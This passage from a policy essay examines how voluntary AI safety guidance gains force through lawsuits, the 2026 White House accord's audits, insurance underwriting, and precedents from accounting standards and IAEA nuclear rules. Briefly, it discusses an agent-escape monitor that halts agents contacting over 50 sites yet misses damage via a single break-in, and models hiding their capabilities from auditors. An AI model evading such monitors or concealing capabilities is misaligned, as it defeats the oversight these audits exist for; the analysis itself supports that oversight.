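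Guidance would be more useful in deciding what OpenAI must do next. California is asking for an injunction, and courts dislike vague ones. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order didn't specify what would be enough. To avoid this problem, a judge could require OpenAI to follow specific published practices. A settlement could do the same. In 2015, the hotel company Wyndham settled an FTC suit over data breaches by agreeing to annual audits under the payment card industry's security standard. Guidance in such an order would bind OpenAI much more firmly than guidance used as evidence, because disobeying a court order can be contempt, but it wouldn't bind other developers.

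### Late and piecemeal rulings

The tug owner's case took four years to get from the storm to the appeal court's decision. Advice on radios was still useful by then, but advice on testing AI agents would be badly out of date. The jury should judge a developer by what was reasonable at the time, so other developers might learn little from the ruling about their current models. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts that California's suit will move fast enough to have any effect without a preliminary injunction. A jury's finding that one company was careless also doesn't bind the next jury, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* produces no finding.

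Some plaintiffs are suing before any catastrophe occurs. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. Private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they themselves lost money or property, so the nonprofits could lose before a judge considers the companies' safety practices. Congress might make damages suits easier. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft bill to do so.

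### Do lawsuits make guidance vaguer?

Lawyers have good reason to warn a developer against endorsing precise advice. If the developer promises to check 200 answers by hand and checks only 150, a plaintiff can use the promise both as a standard the developer failed to meet and as a false statement. But declining to endorse the advice protects the developer only against the deception claim. The South Carolina school district had never endorsed the playground guidelines, and they were still admissible against it.

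The threat of punitive damages can also discourage testing, since a company that finds a danger and does nothing may pay more than one that never looked. Published guidance weakens the incentive to avoid testing, because failing to run a recommended test is itself evidence of carelessness.

Government institutes face less legal risk than the companies. Federal law protects American agencies from most damages claims over policy judgements, so a victim would struggle to win money from CAISI for recommending the wrong test. Private standards bodies are more exposed, including when they demand too little. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), which arose after a man caught HIV from a transfusion, New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against an association that had failed to recommend a screening test for donated blood. An industry group writing AI standards could conclude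 that weak advice is also a legal risk.

There seems to be no direct evidence that fear of lawsuits has weakened any AI institute's text. Pressure to weaken it is more likely to come from companies that comment on drafts and would prefer the word "appropriate" to a number. An institute could meet their fair objections and keep the numbers by stating whom each recommendation is for and whether the practice is established or experimental. Had the guidance included those details, the Phoenix company would have had much less to dispute.

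## Auditors and insurers

Courts usually examine a company's precautions after harm has occurred, but auditors and insurers can do so beforehand. They need a standard to measure the company against, which an AI institute's guidance could provide. Auditing has become a higher priority since September, when six large AI companies promised the White House they would let outsiders check their safety controls.

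### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to do four things:

- Run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems.
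- Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- Bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
- Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this and receive the reports.

The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place at the meeting. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies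 must also announce a timetable for their technical controls by the end of December, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no way of enforcing it. A company that missed every deadline would break no law, and it would take a legal risk only if it told the public that it had met them. But the accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord to reporters as a start.

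### Why an auditor needs criteria

*Defining Suitable Criteria in an Audit Engagement* (Colby, 2020) explains that every audit compares something with a set of criteria. An accountant can't report that a company is "safe" without criteria for safety. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an older American standard, an auditor may examine a company's financial controls only if management has evaluated them using "suitable criteria".

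The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the professional rules for most audits of this kind, expects audit criteria to be objective, measurable, complete, relevant and available to the people who will use the report. It would be hard to measure compliance with much AI guidance, including the Network's request for "appropriate" uncertainty quantification.

The profession's rules also make it easier for auditors to use texts like NIST's. An auditor can ordinarily accept criteria that a group of experts wrote through a fair process, including public comment. If the client or a trade association wrote the criteria without such a process, the auditor has to work out whether they are suitable. Auditors could probably accept a final version of AI 800-2 as criteria for benchmark tests, since NIST put the draft out for comment.

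These rules bind only accountants, however, and the accord lets a company choose an "evaluator" instead. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, accountants must make reports written under other standards easy to tell apart from formal assurance reports. That rule doesn't apply to a specialist testing group. Such a group might spend three weeks trying to make a model escape from its test environment and then describe what happened. Its report could easily be more informative than an accountant's opinion on paperwork, but a customer couldn't compare it with another group's report on another model.

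### Whose criteria will the auditors use?

The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring to halt any agent that contacts more than 50 outside websites in an hour. The auditor stages 40 escapes in which an agent contacts 60 sites, and the monitor halts every one. The auditor can report that the control operates as intended, even though an agent could do enormous damage by breaking into one site. An auditor using criteria set outside the company could have asked whether 50 was a sensible limit.

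The December timetable also suggests that the companies will be checked against their own criteria. The standards are "internal" and due in January, a month after the companies have to hire the people who will do the checking. A developer could adopt the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, but doing so isn't part of any of the four commitments. Stan also names no one from NIST among the officials at the December meeting, though Stan may not have named everyone.

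The companies might instead write criteria together. They promised in the accord to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN story that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority is private, but brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it, and a federal regulator approves its rules. If an AI body lacked those two features, any member that disliked a test result could leave.

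Another set of private criteria, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), gives auditors procedures for checking the controls of companies that develop and train models. So the problem in January will be choosing among sets of criteria, and a company that chooses its own auditor can also choose the criteria it is most likely to meet.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding audit than the accord does. Auditors would verify the developer's own safety claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have deep access to non-public information and would examine models that only the developer's staff use. The proposal includes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one. At present, outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and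 time, and the accord's third commitment doesn't promise them more.

### Critics of the accord

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Her company, Schellman, provides accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that shut out unaccredited competitors. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and acknowledges wanting to protect careful auditors from being undercut.

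Concerns about auditors' conflicts of interest are justified. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. The AI companies' promise of an "independent" auditor includes no such ban.

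Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who does not sell audits, doubts that voluntary measures can work at all. Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu's summary of the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) includes "police yourselves".

Another worry, which Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Accrediting auditors wouldn't solve this, because even an honest, well-qualified auditor can't tell whether a model is hiding its capabilities if nobody has invented a reliable test for that. The institutes can help more than the audit profession here, because their main job is inventing such tests.

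### How private accounting standards became binding

Accounting is the best precedent for how audits can turn a private text into a duty. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave it power over the accounts of listed companies. The SEC could have written the accounting rules itself, but it left most of that work to the accounting profession. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they relied on principles without "substantial authoritative support". In 1973 it recognised the standards of a new private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), as having that support.

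The SEC presumes that a listed company's accounts are misleading if they depart from FASB's standards, and the company may have to correct them or face penalties. Companies must follow each new standard as it takes effect, so the arrangement works like a dynamic reference. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress set conditions for recognising a private standard-setter and gave FASB a steady income from fees on listed companies, so that it no longer depended on donations from the firms it wrote rules for.

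Internal controls are an even closer parallel. In 1992 COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting and finance associations, published a voluntary framework for managing a company's controls. It was about as broad as NIST's AI framework. Ten years later the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and larger ones to have an auditor check them. In 2003 the SEC required management to use a recognised framework developed through due process, including public comment, and named COSO's as one that qualified.

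Nearly every company then used COSO, because Congress had made the assessment compulsory, the SEC had decided what kind of framework was acceptable, and auditors preferred a text they already knew. The committee that wrote COSO had gained no power over anyone, and the SEC hadn't changed the text. NIST's AI guidance could gain force in the same way if Congress required safety audits. The FRONTIER Act would require them and also provides for licensed verifiers. The White House accord provides for an audit but has no regulator to recognise the criteria.

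Recognition also gives companies a reason to lobby over the text. In the early 1990s FASB wanted companies to count stock options as an expense, which would have reduced their reported profits. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to drop the plan. FASB backed down and asked only for disclosure, then made expensing compulsory ten years later. A developer whose best model would fail a compulsory test would have at least as much reason to lobby the Senate.

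### What an adverse report can do

Banks often require a borrower to supply audited accounts with a clean opinion, and can demand early repayment if the borrower doesn't. The SEC generally won't accept accounts with an adverse opinion. The audit profession didn't have to obtain the power to impose either consequence itself.

Suppose an auditor concludes that a developer's monitoring misses most unauthorised actions by its agents. Under the accord, the board committee receives the report and is supposed to make sure that someone fixes the problem. But the committee could accept management's assurance that a fix is coming and let the company release a new model immediately. The four commitments don't require the company to publish the report, so its customers might never hear of it.

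A large customer could give the criteria force through one clause in a contract. No general law requires software companies to get a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on how a firm protects its customers' data, but many pay for one every year because business customers won't sign without it. A bank that wanted to use an AI agent could likewise insist on seeing the safety audit and on having the right to end the contract if the auditor's opinion was adverse. This would put real pressure on companies that sell to cautious businesses, but hardly any on a developer whose customers can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

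### How an underwriter can use guidance

Underwriters decide whether an insurer will cover a customer and at what price. They have an advantage over auditors because the insurer loses money if they judge badly. They can also copy a sentence from an institute's document onto an application form without anyone's permission.

The Phoenix company whose chatbot told a heart patient to rest at home could have followed the Network's advice on human checks because of its insurer. The insurer might refuse to cover the chatbot unless a doctor graded a sample of its answers, or it might offer a discount for doing so. If the premium were $200,000 a year, a 10% discount would save $20,000, while two days of a doctor's time might cost $4,000. The company would then do the check even if it had no interest in the Network's views.

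The insurer could also use the guidance after the injury. Suppose the company had ticked a box confirming that doctors checked the grades, when nobody had. In most American states, an insurer can cancel a policy retroactively if a false answer from the customer affected its decision to insure. The company would then have to defend the negligence suit and pay the patient from its own funds. This is a severe penalty for ignoring voluntary advice, and the patient may also suffer, since they would get nothing if the company were bankrupt.

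In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber insurance policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, for remote and administrative access. Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall. Within two months the two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so the company lost its coverage for the attack.

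### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts University, conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that liability and insurance have done little to improve cybersecurity and are unlikely to do much better for AI. For years many people had expected cyber insurers to act as private regulators, but insurers lacked good data on which precautions prevent losses, and an insurer that asked too much of its customers could lose them to a competitor.

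Their earlier work with Daniel Woods, based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others, helps explain the lack of data. They found that lawyers, often chosen from an insurer's own list, usually direct the investigation after a breach. These lawyers often tell the investigators not to write a full report, to keep damaging documents from plaintiffs. As a result, the insurer may never learn which safeguard failed, even though it pays for the investigation. A developer worried about lawsuits over its AI agents has the same reason to avoid putting its findings in writing.

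Insurers made little use of NIST's frameworks as such. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the research institute RAND examined policies and price schedules that insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers simply charged every customer the same rate, while others started from the customer's revenue or assets and adjusted for its industry and security. Later, when ransomware losses rose, many insurers settled on a short list of required controls, such as multi-factor authentication and offline backups. NIST recommends these too, but insurers did not adopt the rest of its framework, much as British ministers adopted only a few parts of the device code.

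American insurers paid out about 73% of their premiums on stand-alone cyber policies in 2020 and about 43% in 2022, after they had begun demanding better security. Higher prices alone could account for the whole improvement. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier, and if prices only doubled and claims stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 73% to about 37%. A fall in ransom payments in 2022 may also have lowered the ratio. But the ratio stayed low in 2023, when ransom payments reached a record, which is some evidence that the demands helped.

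In a 2023 study, Marsh also compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Customers that had hardened their systems, by switching off unnecessary features and tightening settings, were more than five times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Customers that used multi-factor authentication, which nearly every insurer was demanding, were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer one, and only if they used it everywhere that mattered. Marsh earns money from selling cyber insurance, and companies that harden their systems probably have other good security practices too. Even so, the comparison suggests that insurers had concentrated on the control that was easiest to ask about.

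Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about the first two decades of cyber insurance, but they may be a little too pessimistic about the years since 2021. Insurers can get companies to adopt a specific control quickly, but they are much worse at finding out which control to demand. This will be harder for AI agents because there are few past claims to learn from.

### AI cover in 2026

Insurers have responded to AI partly by refusing to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures a customer or damages property. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It applies to almost any use or development of AI.

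These exclusions give guidance no force because they apply no matter how careful the customer was. A company that followed every recommendation from NIST and the Network would lose the same cover as one that tested nothing. The exclusions may still strengthen the guidance indirectly by sending companies to specialist insurers, who ask more questions.

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. The start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell to 85% from the 95% Armilla found when it assessed the model. Both insurers examine the model themselves, so they need sound test methods more than a certificate of compliance. The Network's advice on uncertainty is relevant to such a policy because an apparent drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

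AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closest to combining guidance, audit and insurance. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up that launched in 2025 and arranges insurance for the agents it certifies. The company maps its requirements to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, among other texts. Desai describes a joint offering with the AICPA that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination and includes new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly testing suits AI better than an annual audit because a developer may replace a model several times a year.

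A business must meet AIUC-1's version of NIST's advice to get and keep this certificate. The company behind the standard earns money from certifying agents, which gives it a reason to be lenient, but unlike an ordinary auditor, it also has an interest in keeping insurance claims low. AIUC-1's links to NIST seem to be mainly to the 2023 framework. An underwriter would learn more from CAISI's newer drafts on testing, because they deal with measuring a particular model.

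None of these products has much influence on frontier developers. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that some people familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay an ordinary claim itself, so it could go without a policy if an underwriter demanded access to its unreleased models. Smaller companies that build products on frontier models are far less able to go without insurance.

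A legislature could make insurance compulsory for frontier developers, as nearly every American state does for drivers. A few private insurers could then keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it, a power that Congress has so far denied to CAISI. Given the experience with cyber insurance, the legislature would be wise to specify some of the tests and make developers share incident data with insurers.

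### Can anyone insure a catastrophe?

Insurance works when losses are frequent enough to price and mostly independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims, so the annual total will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million.

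Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and the danger is a single flaw that would hit them all at once. Each business still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the insurer's average cost is still $100 million a year. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. An insurer that had set aside $130 million would fail that year, when all its customers had claims.

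Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Insurers use caps and exclusions to limit their exposure to such events, so they are least likely to cover the worst AI risks.

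The largest risks may also be too big for any payout to cover. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, the damage could exceed the combined assets of the developer and every insurer. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of liability is no greater for a $5 trillion disaster than for a $500 billion one. An underwriter with a $300 million limit has even less reason to care about the difference.

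American nuclear power shows how insurance can give force to private advice when the government backs the insurance. Each plant owner buys $500 million of liability cover, all owners must contribute to a second layer that brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. The nuclear regulator also requires owners to insure their own sites for $1.06 billion. They get that cover from an insurer they own together, which expects them to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects plants. The insurer uses the institute's ratings in setting premiums, so a bad rating raises the price of cover that owners are required to have, even though the institute has no legal powers. AI developers could set up something similar, but they would have to let inspectors paid partly by their rivals examine their strongest models.

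## The IAEA's nuclear safety standards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, advises governments on nuclear safety and has written safety standards since 1958. Countries are free to ignore most of these standards, but over the decades governments have turned parts of them into treaties, European directives and criminal law. People who want an international AI agency often name the IAEA as their model.

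### Whom the standards bind

The IAEA's Statute lets the agency set safety standards and requires it to apply them to its own operations. The standards also bind a state in any project that uses the agency's materials, equipment or information. Otherwise, the agency applies them only if a state asks. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, governments that accept technical help, or help with a reactor, must sign an agreement to follow the standards in that project. If a government breaks the agreement and doesn't fix the breach in a reasonable time, the agency can end the help and take back what it supplied.

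The IAEA's safety standards bind only countries that want the agency's help, much as a purchasing clause binds only companies that want the contract. A country with its own reactor industry has little to lose by declining that help. An AI institute could set a similar condition without any new law, for instance by lending its testing tools only to governments that agreed to follow its testing advice.

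The standards have three tiers. The top tier, *Fundamental Safety Principles*, sets out ten principles, which use the word "must". The Safety Requirements below it use "shall", and the Safety Guides, which recommend ways to meet the requirements, use "should". Anyone who departs from a guide is supposed to take another measure that protects people equally well. The agency's 35-country Board of Governors has to approve the principles and requirements, but the director general can issue a guide on his own authority.

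Even the word "shall" in an IAEA standard creates no legal duty for a state. The drafters use it so that a national regulator can copy the sentence into its own rules. The IAEA's *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines* notes that many requirements don't name the party that has to meet them, so each country has to specify it. The Network's advice on AI testing uses only "should", so a legislator would have to work out which sentences were essential before writing them into law.

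Regulators also use the standards without adopting them. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that ONR compared its principles for assessing nuclear sites with the IAEA's standards when revising those principles. The IAEA's text therefore influences British operators mainly through what ONR expects of them.

### Two treaties in five months

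In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States later asked the IAEA to have a convention drafted on cooperation in nuclear accidents. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) recounts that governments saw the value of a treaty but expected negotiations to take a long time. They decided to write advice first and perhaps use it in a treaty later. The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents across borders in 1985.

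The Soviet Union was one of the 19 countries that sent experts or observers to the meetings on the voluntary reporting guidelines, but its government didn't warn other countries when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away detected the fallout on 28 April.

On 21 May, the IAEA's board called for two treaties. Experts from 62 countries drafted both between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy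 Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect in February 1987.

The notification treaty keeps much of the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), but changes who must be told about an accident and what they may do with the information.

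| Subject | 1985 guidelines | 1986 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Event to report | An actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and could be of such significance "for another State" |
| Who hears about it | Neighbouring states that have made an arrangement | Every state that the accident affects or may affect, and the IAEA |
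| What to tell them | The facility, the time and nature of the accident, its likely development, the release, the weather, monitoring results and protective measures | Almost the same list, plus the known or assumed cause |
| Confidentiality | Recipients should keep the information confidential | Recipients may use it freely unless the sender gave it in confidence |

The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "significance", so the state that has the accident initially judges whether to report it. The treaty also imposes no fines. If two parties disagree, they must consult each other, and after a year either can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may choose to. Moser, in a commentary that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted,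 regrets this gap and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their military sector. Governments would probably want the same military exception in a treaty on AI incidents.

Chernobyl made the drafting urgent in 1986, and the existing guidelines let the drafters spend less of that summer deciding what a notification should contain. The guidelines alone don't explain the speed. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes a slower case, which had a text but no comparable accident. The IAEA issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage in 1972. Governments discussed a treaty in 1975 and adopted one in 1979, but it didn't enter into force until 1987, fifteen years after the recommendations.

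### A convention without penalties

The 1986 treaties cover what states do after a nuclear accident. Governments took longer to agree on a treaty to prevent accidents. People had suggested a treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s, but governments preferred to keep the standards as recommendations. One reason was that a power station stays in one country, unlike ships and aircraft, which had long been subject to binding international rules. Chernobyl's fallout undermined that argument by crossing borders, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994.

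Many of the convention's duties come from principles that the IAEA published the year before in its Safety Fundamentals. For example, each party must have a regulator, separate it from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and make sure that operators assess a plant's safety before building it and throughout its life. According to the preamble, parties commit to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards. The preamble also mentions international guidelines as a source of up-to-date methods but doesn't require parties to follow them. So the IAEA's general principles became treaty law, while its detailed standards remained advice that the agency could revise without amending the treaty.

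The negotiators applied the convention only to civil nuclear power plants on land, leaving out military reactors, fuel factories and waste. A second treaty, on spent fuel and radioactive waste, followed in 1997.

Officials call the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety an "incentive convention", a term they invented while drafting it. Every three years each party reports on how it has met its duties, and the others read the report, send questions and discuss it in Vienna. No party can fine another. Since the second review meeting, in 2002, the parties have used the IAEA's standards to help with these reviews, so a government that departs from a standard may have to explain why to the other parties.

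In an overview for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, IAEA officials wrote that the reviews had proved early pessimists wrong. Nearly three times as many delegates attended the second meeting as the first, and many governments started publishing their reports. At the third meeting, in 2005, the parties concluded that every party present was complying.

That last conclusion looks weaker since the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Japan's nuclear regulator was then part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the convention's rule that the two functions be separate. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012. Peer review can spread good ideas among governments that want them, but getting a government to fix something it would rather leave alone is harder, and the reviews failed to do that in Japan before the disaster.

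After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required designers of new plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. It would also have required operators of existing plants to use the same objective to look for improvements. That could have been expensive, because more than 400 reactors were already running, many of them decades old.

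In 2014 two-thirds of the parties voting sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States, the most prominent opponent, argued that ratification would take years and leave parties with different obligations in the meantime. This was a fair point, because three-quarters of the parties would have had to ratify the amendment before it took effect, and then only for those that had ratified it. But the same objection would rule out almost any amendment to strengthen a treaty.

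The conference couldn't agree on the amendment. Instead, four years after a disaster that forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, it adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which isn't binding. The declaration contains most of the Swiss objective and a request that countries take the IAEA's standards into account in their national rules. Governments report on it at the regular review meetings.

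If governments wrote a similar convention for AI, each would report every few years on how it made its developers test their models. Another party could ask a government why its largest developer published safety scores without confidence intervals. The government would have to answer, but it would not have to make the developer change its practice before the next meeting.

### The European directives

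The European Union had already written into law the idea that failed in Vienna. A separate 1957 treaty, which created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), governs nuclear energy there. For decades, member states doubted that the treaty gave Euratom any authority over the safety of power stations. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did, in a case about Euratom's membership of the 1994 convention.

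The Council of the European Union adopted a nuclear safety directive in 2009. Much of it restates the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, and its preamble refers to the IAEA's fundamental principles. The change in legal form matters because member states must put a directive into national law. If one doesn't, the European Commission can take that state to the Court of Justice, which can fine it for ignoring the court's judgment.

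In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, the Council added a safety objective close to the Swiss one. New plants must avoid large radioactive releases and any release too early to protect people nearby. For older plants, the objective is a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. The revised directive also requires member states to set penalties for breaking the national rules and to review one another's plants on a chosen topic at least every six years.

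The wording also passed through WENRA, an advisory association of Western European nuclear regulators, which had published objectives for new plants in 2010. WENRA cannot make law, but its members apply the law in their own countries and could agree on a text before politicians had to vote on it. ONR notes that WENRA had used the IAEA's standards for an earlier set of safety levels for existing reactors.

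A separate Euratom directive, from 2013, kept the IAEA's figures for radiation workers' doses but made the limits somewhat stricter. The IAEA's requirements limit a worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. (A millisievert measures the likely harm from radiation; most people receive two or three a year from natural and medical sources.) The directive made 20 the limit for every year and allows up to 50 only if the authorities approve it and the five-year average stays within 20.

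The EU could do this because it already had a legislature, a court and a body that could bring cases. No other group of countries in the 1994 convention had all of these. The EU is also the only member of the Network that can turn an international text on AI into law for 27 countries.

### From a paragraph in Vienna to a crime in Leeds

The IAEA's nonbinding standards have become binding most thoroughly in the transport of radioactive material. Despite its title, *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025) is a safety standard, so it does not bind the agency's member states. But anyone who sends a radioactive package abroad must follow rules taken almost word for word from it.

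Suppose a company near Oxford sends medical isotopes by road to a hospital in Leeds. Under the IAEA's text, the dose rate on the outside of an ordinary package may not exceed 2 millisieverts an hour. At that rate, a person pressed against the package would receive 1 millisievert, the agency's annual limit for a member of the public, in half an hour. The dose rate a metre away may not exceed 0.1 millisieverts an hour, at which the same dose would take ten hours.

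A United Nations committee copies the limit into its model rules for all dangerous goods, which are also only recommendations. The countries that belong to ADR, a binding European treaty on carrying dangerous goods by road, then put the limit into the treaty's annexes. British regulations of 2009 forbid anyone to carry dangerous goods in breach of ADR. If the company sends its package even though it gives off 2.4 millisieverts an hour, the company commits a criminal offence, and ONR can prosecute.

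If the package had gone by sea, the limit would have come from the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, which became compulsory in 2004 under the main treaty on safety at sea. If it had gone by air, the limit would have come from technical instructions that the UN's aviation agency issues under the Chicago Convention. The code and the instructions each add rules for their own kind of transport but take their radiation limits from the IAEA. Everyone accepts this arrangement mainly because it lets a shipper prepare one package for a lorry, a ship and a plane. A country that used a different limit would delay deliveries to its own hospitals.

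The text also suits this use because it is full of numbers and physical tests. For example, the strongest common type of package must survive a nine-metre drop onto a hard surface and then half an hour in a fire at 800°C. Where the regulations describe an action without specifying who must take it, the IAEA leaves each government to assign the responsibility. National officials have to specify who is responsible and add penalties, but they need to make few changes to the technical content.

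Countries differ in how they adopt new editions. The Canadian rules make a dynamic reference to the IAEA's regulations, citing them "as amended". According to The Compliance Center, a new edition applies two years after publication or six months after it is available in both English and French, whichever is later. The latest edition was published in December 2025, so on those terms it can't bind Canadian shippers before December 2027. Like Ohio's security law and unlike the Texas AI law, the Canadian rules give companies time to adapt.

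The agency also needs time to revise its standards. It began the latest revision in November 2021 and took four years, according to *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) by the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body. Companies can keep using some designs from the 1980s until the end of 2035.

Industry played a large part in the revision. A WNTI consultant reports that the agency accepted many of the institute's proposals and rejected every proposal from others that the institute considered inappropriate. Some of the results are reasonable. Certain packages used to fail a test if it raised the dose rate at their surface by more than 20%. A package reading 5 microsieverts an hour (a microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert) therefore failed if the rate rose by just over 1, though such a rise was harmless and hard to measure. The rate for such a package may now rise by up to 10. Still,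 it is worrying that an industry can claim to have stopped every change it disliked, especially when many countries will copy the result into law with little further debate. If governments start copying the Network's documents in the same way, AI developers will have just as much reason to attend every drafting meeting.

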